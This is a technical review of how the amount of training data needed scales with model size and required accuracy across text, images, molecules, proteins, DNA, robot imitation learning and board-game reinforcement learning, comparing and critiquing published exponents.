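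The exponent of 1.4 from Hestness and colleagues does not have to contradict Chinchilla's exponent of 1, even for the same text, because the two teams asked different questions. The Hestness team fixed the dataset and looked for the model that got the most out of it, however much computation that took. The Chinchilla team fixed the compute budget and assumed that fresh text was always available. With a fixed dataset, a larger model does worse only if it overfits, and the Hestness team had switched off most of the usual safeguards against overfitting. The Chinchilla formula leaves overfitting out, so for a fixed D its loss keeps falling as N grows, and there is no best model size.

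Baidu's exponents of 0.69 to 0.78 describe how model size should grow with data, whereas Kaplan's similar exponent of 0.74 for overfitting describes how data must grow with model size. For a developer with a limited dataset, Baidu's results therefore imply that data needs to grow faster than the model, while Kaplan's implies that it can grow more slowly. The two studies used different network designs and different criteria, and either could explain the disagreement. Kaplan's team asked how much data keeps overfitting small, not which model is best.

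The fixed-dataset question matters most where nature or history limits the supply of data. *ProteomeLM* describes models that learn from proteomes, the full sets of proteins that organisms make. The team trained models of four sizes on 160 million proteins, going over the data 210 times. The loss improved as the models grew from 5.6 million to 112 million parameters, but a model with 328 million did no better and sometimes did worse. Changing the shape of the largest model didn't help, and the team concluded that there was too little data. *Data-optimal scaling of paired antibody language models* applies the Baidu approach to antibodies, with five model sizes on each of three datasets, so a power law would be fitted to only three points, one per dataset.

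### Images, video and mathematics

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) asked the compute-budget question for other kinds of data. The OpenAI team, which included several researchers from Kaplan's earlier study, trained models to predict images, short videos, images paired with captions, and the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems, all converted into tokens. In the simplest image models, a token is one colour value of one pixel, so a picture of 32 by 32 pixels takes 3,072 tokens. Other image models used pictures of 64 by 64 pixels that a program had compressed into 256 or 1,024 codes, each serving as one token.

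In every domain, the best model size grew as compute raised to a power between 0.64 and 0.75, which means that data grew as model size raised to a power between 0.33 and 0.56. The team suggested 0.4 as a reasonable middle value, at which a model ten times larger would need only 2.5 times more data. They called the growth "unambiguously sub-linear", but noted that they hadn't yet trained models large enough for the rule to imply far fewer tokens than parameters.

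Their results on images show roughly how noisy the exponents are. The team shrank about 100 million web pictures to three resolutions and measured the data exponent at each. It was 0.56 at 8 by 8 pixels, 0.33 at 16 by 16 and 0.54 at 32 by 32. These values span the whole range found across domains and show no trend with resolution. The much smaller difference between video (0.41) and mathematics (0.45) therefore means very little.

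### Measurement error or real differences

In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Villalobos, a researcher at Epoch AI, compared published exponents and found that they were often far from 1 and from each other. A commenter read the range of his chart as roughly 0.3 to 1.6. Villalobos thought the measurements were too noisy to refute exact proportion, which he still considered more likely than not. He pointed out that theory supports proportion for some simple networks, that Chinchilla was the most careful measurement for language, and that the methods used by Henighan's team had turned out to be suboptimal for text.

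Later work on text has made his suspicion about the low exponents more plausible. When Porian's team corrected Kaplan's setup step by step, the data exponent rose from 0.20 to 1.01. Henighan and colleagues left embeddings out of the parameter count, as Kaplan's team had. They also skipped the batch-size correction that Kaplan's team had made, saying it would have required more experiments in each domain. In text, both omissions make the need for data seem to grow more slowly than it does.

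Even in newer studies of language, the learning rate can change the estimated data exponent. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) examined a network design whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and its fits imply an exponent of 0.74. The paper notes that another team had found similar values, then reproduced Chinchilla's by using one fixed learning rate in all the runs. An exponent of 0.74 for another kind of data would therefore be weak evidence that the kind of data explains the value.

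There is still reason to think the data exponent differs between domains. It depends on how fast the loss falls with model size compared with how fast it falls with data, and there is no obvious reason for that ratio to be the same for images or proteins as for English. The rate for model size does vary, since Henighan and colleagues measured 0.24 for the smallest images, 0.13 for larger ones and 0.07 for text. However, the best split of compute varied much less. If the flaws in the method affected all domains to a similar degree, this suggests that the two rates rise and fall together, keeping their ratio fairly steady even where learning is much slower.

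The figures also measure different things. For images, the Baidu figure of 1.75 is more than three times the highest OpenAI figure, but Baidu's comes from a fixed dataset and OpenAI's from a fixed compute budget. The Baidu models labelled pictures, while the OpenAI models predicted pixels. These differences could explain the gap without any measurement error.

### Molecules

Chemistry is a better test because two groups recently ran large compute-controlled experiments on the same kind of data. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text. In SMILES, the most common notation, ethanol is CCO. A language model can learn to predict the next symbol in these strings, and drug designers use such models to propose new compounds.

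Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models*, trained 300 models on molecules written in five notations. SMILES and DeepSMILES write a molecule atom by atom, while SAFE, FragSeq and FragLink divide it into larger fragments. For each notation, the team trained eight model sizes, from 1 million to 650 million parameters, on 100 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 3 billion tokens. Each of these runs started from scratch and went over its data once. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the training compute ranged from 6 × 10^14 to about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. The largest run used less than a twenty-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

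The team then fitted the Chinchilla formula to each notation and reported that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.52 for SMILES and by 0.67 for FragSeq, with the other notations in between. If this ratio, D/N, grows as C^s, the data exponent is (1+s)/(1−s), because D × N grows as C. The exponent is 0.56 for SMILES and 0.71 for FragSeq, so data would still need to grow, but clearly more slowly than the model.

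The study's numbers are inconsistent. The fitted constants put the data exponent, α/β, between 0.04 and 0.16, so low that the need for data would hardly grow. But a list of the best ratios at the lowest and highest compute budgets implies exponents of 0.19 for SMILES and 1.56 for SAFE. In that list, the best ratio for SAFE rises with compute, although the team reports elsewhere that the ratio falls for all five notations.

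The design partly explains why the estimates are fragile. The grid contains only the smallest model on the smallest dataset at the lowest budget, and only the largest model on the largest dataset at the highest, so the best split at either end is an extrapolation. For SMILES at the lowest budget, the stated optimum of about 140,000 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 27,000 parameters, but the smallest model trained had a million. For the other four notations, the ratio falls in every table, but how fast it falls differs from table to table.

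Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, tested models with 500,000 to 1 billion parameters and also found that the best amount of data grows more slowly than the best model size. As the compute budget rose from 3 × 10^15 to 10^19 FLOP, the best model size grew from 2.5 million parameters to 700 million, while the data grew only from 200 million tokens to 2.4 billion. The best ratio fell from 80 tokens per parameter to about 3.4. The data exponent is 0.45, and the team's 68% interval corresponds to 0.32 to 0.69.

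Two groups with different data and models thus found exponents below 1. This is the best evidence so far of a domain where the data needed doesn't grow in proportion to model size, but it isn't conclusive. Balaji and colleagues note that their result is close to Kaplan's for language, which later corrections overturned. They also used one peak learning rate and roughly one batch size for all models. In text, Porian's estimate reached 1 only after the team tuned the learning rate and batch size for each model size.

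The exponent is hard to estimate precisely, partly because the loss changes so little near the optimum. Balaji and colleagues found that a fixed 20 tokens per parameter came within 1% of the best loss at every budget they tested, although the true optimum shifted from about 80 tokens per parameter to about 3. But 1% matters at the top of the range, where going from 300 million parameters to 1 billion, with data in proportion, takes 11 times more compute and lowers the loss by about 1%.

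For some purposes, a lower loss may not justify the extra resources. When Balaji and colleagues used their models to design molecules with chosen properties, performance levelled off at around 5 million parameters. Xu and colleagues object that scores on such tests depend mostly on the search procedure and how it rewards candidates, so they tested how well models predict the properties of known molecules instead. Larger models did steadily better on solubility and two other physical measurements, but results on toxicity and side effects were erratic. On one toxicity test, the best models for several molecular notations had only 16 million parameters. So someone who wants a property predictor has more reason to add training data than someone who wants a generator for a search program.

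### Proteins and DNA

For proteins, by contrast, the published results imply that data should grow faster than model size. In *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) trained models of 5 million to 650 million parameters on 6.5 to 20.8 billion tokens, where a token is one amino acid. Using one of the Chinchilla methods, they found that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.27 and the best amount of data as compute to the power of 0.71. Data would then grow as model size to the power of 2.6, so a model ten times larger would need over 400 times as much data.

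That number is too unreliable to use in a forecast. All the models levelled off at about the same loss, regardless of their size or how much data they had, so there was little difference from which to calculate the best split between model size and data. The team concluded that none of its fits to the loss was informative. A separate analysis of how fast models reached the plateau gave an optimum of 50.6 billion parameters for a budget of 10^17 FLOP. With that budget, a model of that size could process about 330,000 amino acids, or around a thousand proteins.

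Serrano and colleagues trained a protein model with 35 million parameters for one hour on a single chip. Its perplexity, roughly the number of amino acids it is choosing among at each position, was 11.4. Using figures from another paper, they compare this with 11.0 for a model of 15 billion parameters and 10.8 for one of 100 billion. If the comparison is fair, the extra parameters and data lowered perplexity only slightly. But perplexity may not capture what larger models gain. *The DNA dialect*, a review of models for biological sequences, reports that protein models without further training for a task stop improving consistently somewhere above 1 to 4 billion parameters. It also cites a study in which the model with 100 billion parameters did best after such training.

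According to the same review, scaling laws for DNA models are still largely unstudied. Shah, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a partial measurement in *dnaHNet*. They trained models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on DNA from bacteria and other single-celled organisms. Their network learns to group nucleotides, the letters of DNA, into chunks of about six, so that its largest part has fewer units to process. At a compute budget of 8 × 10^19 FLOP, the best version of their network trained on 140 billion nucleotides, while StripedHyena2, a leading design that reads each nucleotide separately, did best with a larger model and 68 billion nucleotides.

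We can't estimate an exponent from a single compute budget, but the comparison shows how much the coefficient depends on the network. If the usual estimate of training compute (6 × parameters × training tokens) roughly holds for StripedHyena2, its best model had about 200 million parameters and trained on about 350 nucleotides per parameter. That is far above Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, though a nucleotide is one of only four letters and carries much less information than a piece of a word. Limisiewicz and colleagues found a related effect in text, where grouping more bytes together lowers the computation per byte, so the same compute budget covers more data.

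### Does stable structure predict where data helps?

Rodchenko, Noy and Scherrer (2025) argue in *Not Every AI Problem is a Data Problem* that whether more data is worth collecting depends on the domain. They think it is worthwhile where patterns in the data are stable over time and persist at different scales. Their prime example is translation, because the rules of a language change slowly, the same regularities appear in sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, and developers know what to collect when they add a language. They make similar claims for drug discovery, because biological processes are stable, and for robots and self-driving cars, whose sensor logs cover a growing number of rare situations.

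Their contrasting case is misinformation, where new techniques of deception replace old ones, so past examples are a poor guide to future ones. Even a developer who never enlarges the model must keep collecting new examples, a recurring need that a power law in model size (N) leaves out.

The argument includes no exponents, and the measurements above support it only in part. By the Baidu team's figures, doubling the data cuts errors by about 8.5% in translation and 19% in speech recognition. The two error measures differ, but these figures don't suggest that data helps most in translation. Molecules fit the argument better, since the loss falls smoothly with more data, but the lower loss didn't lead to better designs in the tests by Balaji and colleagues. Proteins are harder to reconcile with it. Evolution has preserved their patterns over very long periods, yet Serrano's models stopped improving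 early. Stable structure may be necessary for data to keep helping, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

A known grammar or conservation law can reduce the need for data. *The Structure Gap* (2026) points out that such a rule can replace an unlimited number of examples because it determines the answer in cases nobody has observed. Without one, the paper argues, a larger model may fit the observed cases more flexibly but can't guarantee the right answer in regions the data never covered. The most stable domains may therefore be those where engineers can build known rules into the model and collect less data.

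Balaji and colleagues tested their chemistry models on the molecules least like the training data. The smallest model's loss on these was 2.4 times its loss on ordinary test molecules, while the largest model's was 1.3 times. On molecules heavier than those in training, the ratio fell from 5.9 for the smallest model to 2.8 for the largest. So larger models trained on more tokens handled unfamiliar molecules much better, but a gap remained. The gap narrowed as models grew when they were trained on two broad collections, of 100 million and 1.5 billion molecules, but widened with two narrow collections of 1.9 million each. Training the larger models meant repeating those small collections many times, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of narrow coverage from that of repetition. Adding tokens in proportion to parameters didn't help with unfamiliar molecules when the tokens came from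 the same small set.

The table below puts the measurements in a common form. "Dataset" means the team looked for the best model for a fixed dataset, and "compute" means it looked for the best split of a fixed compute budget.

| Domain | Unit of data | Held fixed | Data exponent | Range tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, for comparison | Byte | Compute | 0.90 to 1.00 | 50 million to 7 billion parameters | Limisiewicz and colleagues |
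| Text | Word | Dataset | 1.3 to 1.45 | 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word dataset | Hestness and colleagues |
| Text | Character | Dataset | 1.1 to 1.3 | 0.01% to 4% of the same dataset | Hestness and colleagues |
| Image recognition | Labelled image | Dataset | 1.75 | About 1,000 to 800,000 images | Hestness and colleagues |
| Speech recognition | Hour of audio | Dataset | About 1.3, from two points | 1.7 and 6 million parameters | Hestness and colleagues |
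| Image prediction | Colour value or image code | Compute | 0.33 to 0.56 | About 10,000 to 1 billion parameters | Henighan and colleagues |
| Video prediction | Image code | Compute | 0.41 | About 100 hours of video | Henighan and colleagues |
| Mathematics problems | Character | Compute | 0.45 | Problems generated during training | Henighan and colleagues |
| Molecules | Symbol or fragment | Compute | 0.56 to 0.71 as reported; 0.04 to 1.56 from its other figures | 6 × 10^14 to 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP | Xu and colleagues |
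| Molecules | Symbol | Compute | 0.45 (0.32 to 0.69) | 3 × 10^15 to 10^19 FLOP | Balaji and colleagues |
| Proteins | Amino acid | Compute | 2.6, from an uninformative fit | 5 to 650 million parameters | Serrano and colleagues |
| DNA | Nucleotide | Compute | None, only one budget | 8 × 10^19 FLOP | Shah and colleagues |

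## Data and the accuracy required

Even when data and model size grow in proportion, each enlargement improves the system less than the one before. The 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula puts Chinchilla's loss at about 1.97, of which more parameters and data could remove only about 0.16, the reducible part. The rest is E, the floor set by the unpredictability of text. Making both the model and its dataset ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute and lowers the reducible part to 0.07. A second tenfold increase in both multiplies compute by 100 again and lowers the reducible part to 0.03, an improvement less than half as large as the first.

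### The cost of halving the error

Suppose a model is so large that only the amount of data limits it. Its reducible error then falls as D^(−β), where β is the exponent of the data penalty in the Chinchilla formula. Multiplying the data by m multiplies the error by m^(−β), so halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times more data:

| β | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
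|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times more | 100 times more |
| 0.37 (2024 refit) | 7 times more | 500 times more |
| 0.28 (Chinchilla as first published) | 12 times more | 3,700 times more |
| 0.1 | 1,000 times more | 10 billion times more |

The first row is familiar from opinion polls, where halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents. In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) note that even this rate of improvement is considered poor in numerical computing. They put the exponents of language models at 0.05 to 0.1, and conclude that further progress by scale alone would use an unsustainable amount of energy.

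Such low exponents describe the whole loss, including the floor it can't fall below. One reply to the three physicists is that the reducible part falls much faster, with an exponent of about a third. They answer that this doesn't help, because the floor soon makes up most of the loss. If the exponent is a third and the floor is just 1% of the starting loss, this happens once the data or parameters have grown about a million-fold.

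The arithmetic is right, but halving the whole loss is a strange target because some of the loss would remain however much data the model had, just as no amount of data would help a forecaster predict fair coin tosses more than half the time. If the refit is correct, over 90% of Chinchilla's loss is irreducible in this way, so the exponent for the reducible part, β, is the better guide to how much data greater accuracy requires. However, nobody can observe the irreducible loss. Researchers infer it from the same curve that gives them β, and a lower value would leave more error to remove and imply a smaller β.

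### Intrinsic dimension

The leading explanation of why β is small is geometric. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that a network learns to place its data on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw input. A photograph of a thousand pixels is a list of a thousand numbers, but if every photograph in a collection shows the same cup on a turntable, a single number, the turntable's angle, is enough to identify each one. The intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a data point on such a surface.

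Covering a surface finely takes many more points when its dimension, d, is high. If a ten-metre corridor has a thermometer at every metre, halving the gap between them raises the number needed from 10 to 20. On a floor ten metres square, halving the gap raises it from 100 to 400, and in a hall that is also ten metres high, from 1,000 to 8,000. In general, halving the gap multiplies the number of points by 2^d, which is 1,024 in ten dimensions.

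The exponent follows from how the error depends on the gap:

1. With n thermometers in d dimensions, the gap between neighbours shrinks as n^(−1/d).
2. If the temperature varies smoothly and each estimate copies the nearest reading, the error is proportional to the gap. The squared error then falls as n^(−2/d).
3. If each estimate instead follows a straight line between neighbouring readings, the error is proportional to the square of the gap, and the squared error falls as n^(−4/d).

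Many neural networks compute functions made of flat pieces, like the straight lines in step 3, so Sharma and Kaplan predict an exponent of about 4/d. In their version, the network's parameters take the place of the thermometers. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), by Bahri, Dyer and colleagues including Sharma and Kaplan, extended the argument to data. The distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), and the loss shrinks with it.

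By the 4/d rule, halving the error takes 2^(d/4) times as much data, which is twice as much in 4 dimensions, about 7 times as much in 11 and 1,024 times as much in 40. The rule assumes that the quantity being measured varies smoothly. If the temperature jumped from one spot to the next, extra thermometers would help less. Succi and colleagues estimate that for a signal as rough as the velocity of a turbulent fluid, the exponent would be only a third as large.

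If the account is right, it also explains why data and model size grow in proportion. The penalties for too few parameters and too little data would both shrink with an exponent of 4/d. The ratio of these exponents, which determines how data grows with model size, would therefore be 1 for any value of d. Bahri and colleagues derive this equality for a class of linear models. It would also explain why the best split of compute varied so little between domains in Henighan's measurements. A domain could then need data in exact proportion to model size and still need a very large increase in both to improve accuracy.

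The theory also covers small models with far more data than parameters. The gap between such a model's error and the lowest error it can reach falls as 1/D, as in linear regression, so halving the gap takes only twice the data. Bahri and colleagues confirmed this exponent of 1 for several kinds of network and dataset. But the gain is limited, because the model soon gets close to its lowest error, and only more parameters can reduce that further.

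### How well the theory fits

Sharma and Kaplan first tested the rule on artificial problems, where they could control the dimension. A "teacher" network with random parameters turned between 2 and 19 input numbers into outputs, and "student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited examples. The researchers estimated d from the distances between neighbouring data points inside the trained students, and this estimate closely matched 4 divided by the exponent for model size. Bahri and colleagues varied the number of examples instead and also found exponents close to 4/d.

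In another of Sharma and Kaplan's tests, the teacher added together the answers to two unrelated problems, one with three inputs and one with six. The measured dimension was about the sum of the two, but the exponent matched the six-input problem alone. If a learner can split a task into independent parts, the difficulty therefore depends only on the hardest part, and the overall dimension overstates it.

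The evidence from real data is weaker. In Sharma and Kaplan's experiments, the rule fitted CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, quite well. But Bahri and colleagues call the relationship "less clear" across standard image collections. They found that the exponent depends more on the pictures than on the question asked about them. Adding random noise to the pictures changed it strongly, but merging 100 categories into fewer, broader ones had no visible effect.

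Language fits the theory worst. Kaplan's exponent for model size, 0.076, implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2. That measurement fits only a weaker form of the theory, in which 4/d is a minimum for the exponent. When Sharma and Kaplan took all the data points from a single passage of text, the dimension was about 7. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports dimensions between 5 and 38 for a range of models. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) infers a dimension of 5.7 from the Chinchilla exponent, using 2/d in place of 4/d.

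Part of the spread comes from the measuring method, which Sharma and Kaplan found less reliable above about 20 dimensions. The estimates are too far apart to be useful for forecasting. Under the 4/d rule, halving the error takes about 3 times as much data if the dimension is 6, and about 6 million times as much if it is 90.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent without using intrinsic dimension. Their argument is about how far back in a text a model can usefully look:

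1. Words that are further apart are more weakly related. In TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-written stories, the strength of the relation falls as distance to the power of −0.88.
2. A model can use a relation only if it stands out from chance patterns in the training text, and those shrink as one over the square root of the number of tokens. Doubling the usable distance therefore takes 2^(2 × 0.88), or about 3.4, times more text.
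3. Seeing further back makes the next word less uncertain, but slowly. The remaining reducible uncertainty falls as distance to the power of −0.325.
4. Together these give an exponent of 0.325 / (2 × 0.88), or about 0.185.

For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the same calculation gives 0.141. Models that the team trained from scratch improved at rates consistent with both predictions, with no constant adjusted to fit. This is a more demanding test than any the geometric theory has passed for language, but it covers a small range. The models could use only a few tens of preceding tokens, whereas the largest current models train on trillions of tokens and read passages of 100,000 tokens or more.

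The two exponents imply that halving the reducible error takes about 40 times more text for TinyStories and 140 times more for WikiText, compared with 7 times under the Chinchilla refit. The studies differ in their texts, their scale and how they fit the floor, so their results don't contradict each other, but the gap shows that even for language, the amount of data needed for greater accuracy is uncertain. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review by Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), treats the origin of scaling laws as an open question. The leading hypothesis is that they reflect the statistical structure of the data, though Lavie, Levi and Kahn warn that the exponents can also change with how the network learns and how engineers prepare the data.

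### The scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws show poor returns, even though they are smooth and reliable. He defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss and calculates from Kaplan's curves that data must grow as the 11th power of accuracy, parameters as the 13th and compute as the 20th. On Kaplan's chart, lowering the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times more compute. The charts look encouraging because both axes are logarithmic, which makes even a very steep rise in resources appear as a straight line.

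Ord's powers describe the whole loss, so the objection to Succi's argument applies here too. If accuracy means 1 divided by the reducible error, the Chinchilla refit implies that data must grow as the 2.7th power of accuracy. That is still steep, but computer scientists routinely deal with such growth, whereas they would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it needed grew as the 11th power. Ord adds that the Chinchilla results look even worse than a power law because the curve of loss against compute flattens out, but a floor on the loss would produce the same flattening.

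Ord also argues that better algorithms don't solve the problem. He cites an estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, but this lowers only the coefficient, not the exponent. A coefficient that keeps falling can still make up for a bad exponent, however. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, combines the threefold gain with a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware and gets a tenfold increase in effective compute every 1.6 years at constant spending. At that rate, Ord's factor of a million takes about ten years.

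Ord allows that developers' spending may still be worthwhile, because financial returns may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. In his view, systems that could do more than half of all human work would justify enormous costs. Whether data remains affordable at high accuracy then depends on how much a small fall in error is worth.

### From lower error to useful work

One argument for optimism is that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish, because errors add up over many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and can't correct its mistakes. It completes t steps with probability p^t, so the longest task it finishes at least half the time has about ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. That is about 69 steps if p is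 99%, and about 693 if p is 99.9%. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, even though the model could finish tasks about ten times longer.

This changes how impressive the gain looks, but the power law remains. When errors are rare, the length of task a system can complete is inversely proportional to its error rate per step, so doubling the length requires halving the error rate. If the error rate falls as D^(−0.37), where D is the amount of data, halving it takes about 7 times as much data. For the system's value to keep pace with the data, a task twice as long would have to be worth about 7 times as much.

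Real models also violate both assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model that answered without reasoning first, which had 32 billion parameters, had the correct total less than half the time. Models were more likely to err when they could see their earlier errors. Larger models kept a correct total for more turns, but only models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by past mistakes.

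Usefulness may also jump at a threshold. The LessWrong reply gives the example of a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem when a $100 query on the same problem achieves nothing. Extra accuracy is worth little until it crosses such a threshold, and then it is worth a great deal. Average accuracy over all text would barely change at that point.

Revenue figures seem to support the optimists, but they are hard to interpret. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ben West pointed to OpenAI charts showing computing capacity and revenue both roughly tripling each year, and suggested that the value of AI might be growing exponentially along with its cost. Ord replied that such an exact match would be a fluke if compute were causing the revenue, and thought it more likely that revenue determines how much compute the company can buy.

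Controlled experiments avoid this problem, and so far they have found modest gains. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators work with one of 13 language models or with none. Ten times more training compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%. In a second experiment, published under the same title, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Ten times more compute cut the time by 6.3%. If that rate held, halving the time through compute alone would take over ten billion times more compute, an even worse return than Ord found for the loss.

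The people may have been the limit, however, since the quality of the models' own output kept rising with compute while the quality of the work people handed in with a model's help did not. Participants also used a plain chat window with few tools, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that carry out whole tasks themselves. And a small percentage can be worth a lot across an economy. Merali estimates that continued scaling could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade.

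### The curse of precision

In physical work, the required accuracy is often a tolerance in millimetres, and a robot either meets it or fails. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how many demonstrations a robot arm needs as the tolerance tightens. They worked entirely in simulation, with more than 100 training runs on three tasks:

- **Peg insertion:** the arm puts a square peg into a square hole. The tolerance is the clearance between them, from 10 mm down to 4 mm.
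- **Cuboid stacking:** the arm balances one slender block on another. The tolerance is half the width of the blocks' base, also from 10 mm down to 4 mm.
- **Ball rolling:** the arm sends a ball through a circular target with a radius between 200 mm and 35 mm.

The arm learned by imitation. A script with access to the exact position of every object generated the demonstrations for the first two tasks, and a separately trained system generated them for the third. The arm had to rely on cameras for insertion and stacking, but it received the state of the scene directly for ball rolling.

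At each tolerance, the failure rate fell roughly as a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent shrank as the tolerance tightened. The team's fitted constants allow a calculation of how many demonstrations each success rate requires. At 10 mm, for instance, the natural logarithm of the failure rate is 5.08 − 0.72 × ln(demonstrations), which reaches 50% failures at about 3,000 demonstrations. For peg insertion, the results are:

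| Clearance | Exponent | Data needed to halve the failures | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times more | 3,000 | 28,000 |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times more | 6,500 | 100,000 |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4.1 times more | 18,000 | 470,000 |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7 times more | 24,000 | 2.3 million |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times more | 47,000 | About 200 million |

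The larger figures are extrapolations, too uncertain to plan a project around. The team's example training sets contain 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. At 4 mm and 90% success, rounding the exponent to two decimals is enough to leave a range of about 140 million to 380 million demonstrations. The trend is still clear, and it also appears in the other two tasks. In stacking, the exponent drops from 0.26 at 10 mm to 0.06 at 4 mm, and in ball rolling it drops from 0.50 for the largest target to 0.07 for the smallest.

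The team proposes the relation log(N) ∝ 1/(P − c) to describe how the need for data grows with precision. N is the number of demonstrations, not the parameter count, P is the tolerance, and c is the tightest tolerance the system could ever reach. Under this relation, each halving of the tolerance multiplies the data required by a larger factor than the one before, whereas under a power law the factor would stay the same. As P approaches c, the number of demonstrations goes to infinity.

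The relation's almost perfect fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the team calculated the number of demonstrations needed for each success rate from the fitted power laws instead of observing it. For peg insertion, the 15 points on the final curves derive from ten fitted numbers, and the curves have seven adjustable constants. Each of the underlying results also comes from a single training run, scored by the average of its three best evaluations. In the table, the acceleration is obvious at 90% success but irregular at 50%. The experiments give good evidence that tighter tolerances require many more demonstrations, but weaker evidence for this particular formula.

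The limit c depends on the whole system. For peg insertion, it was 2.35 mm in the standard set-up, with one fixed camera and one on the wrist. Removing the wrist camera raised it to 3.85 mm. Varying only the objects' positions, instead of their positions, sizes and angles, lowered it to 1.00 mm.

Changing the demonstrations had almost as large an effect. The standard script paused at the hole to correct its alignment twice, and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. A more direct script pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time. When the team trained only on the direct script's successes, c fell to 1.27 mm. The standard script's corrections had apparently made learning harder, because similar camera views led to different movements.

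Model size also mattered. In ball rolling, the first network the team tried hardly improved with more demonstrations, and the power law appeared only with a much larger network.

All the values of c lie below the tightest clearance tested, so they are extrapolations too. If they are roughly right, no number of demonstrations like these could teach a robot without a wrist camera to insert a peg with 3 mm of clearance, but the same robot could learn to do it with the camera. Engineers have long achieved high precision without training data by programming controllers from exact models of the robot and its surroundings, so the steep data requirements in the table apply to precision learned by imitation.

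## Data and the size or length of the task in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of its own attempts instead of from examples of what to do. It acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a computer terminal, and receives a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training algorithm makes the actions that led to a high reward more likely. A data point may be a single interaction with the environment or a complete attempt, and longer tasks take more interactions per attempt. A thousand interactions make up a hundred attempts at a ten-step task but only one attempt at a thousand-step task.

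A reward at the end of a long attempt doesn't show which actions earned it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. The algorithm therefore also reinforces actions that made no difference, and a long attempt contains more of them. Success also becomes rarer as tasks get longer. By the formula Sinha's team used for independent steps, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 10 steps about once in 3 attempts, but 100 steps only once in 38,000. Until it succeeds, every attempt earns the same reward, so the algorithm can't distinguish good actions from bad ones.

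### Larger boards

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, varied the size of the problem using the game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Because the rules are the same at every size, Jones could train about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and compare them with a program that plays perfectly on all of those boards.

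The networks learned with AlphaZero, a method in which a network plays against itself. Before each move, a search program guided by the network looks ahead through possible continuations and finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. The network trains on these better moves, so it plays the next games better.

Each time Jones enlarged the board by one row and one column, perfect play took seven times more compute. The 9 by 9 board has nine times as many cells as the 3 by 3 board, but took about 118,000 times more compute. No single power law describes this growth, because the exponent keeps rising. From 3 by 3 to 4 by 4, compute grew as the number of cells to the power of 3.4, and from 8 by 8 to 9 by 9, to the power of 8.3. If the trend continued to 19 by 19, the size of a Go board, perfect play would take about 280 million times more compute than on the 9 by 9 board.

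Perfect play is a demanding standard, and the gap in skill between a beginner and a perfect player is wider on a bigger board. The compute needed to do any better than random play grew more slowly, by a factor of four for each added row according to Jones, although his printed constants give a factor of about two.

The number of training samples seems to have grown much less than the compute. Jones capped the length of each run at levels he chose in preliminary work. Between the smallest and largest boards, the cap on samples rose 5-fold, from 400 million to 2 billion, while the cap on compute rose 100,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the size of the largest network allowed, which grew from 4 layers of 2 neurons to 8 layers of 1,024. The caps only roughly indicate what each board requires, but they suggest that a larger board needs a much larger network and only modestly more data.

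Jones fitted curves to these relationships on small boards, and the curves predicted the results on larger ones. The predictions improved with each board added to the fit. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), other researchers found similar scaling with compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

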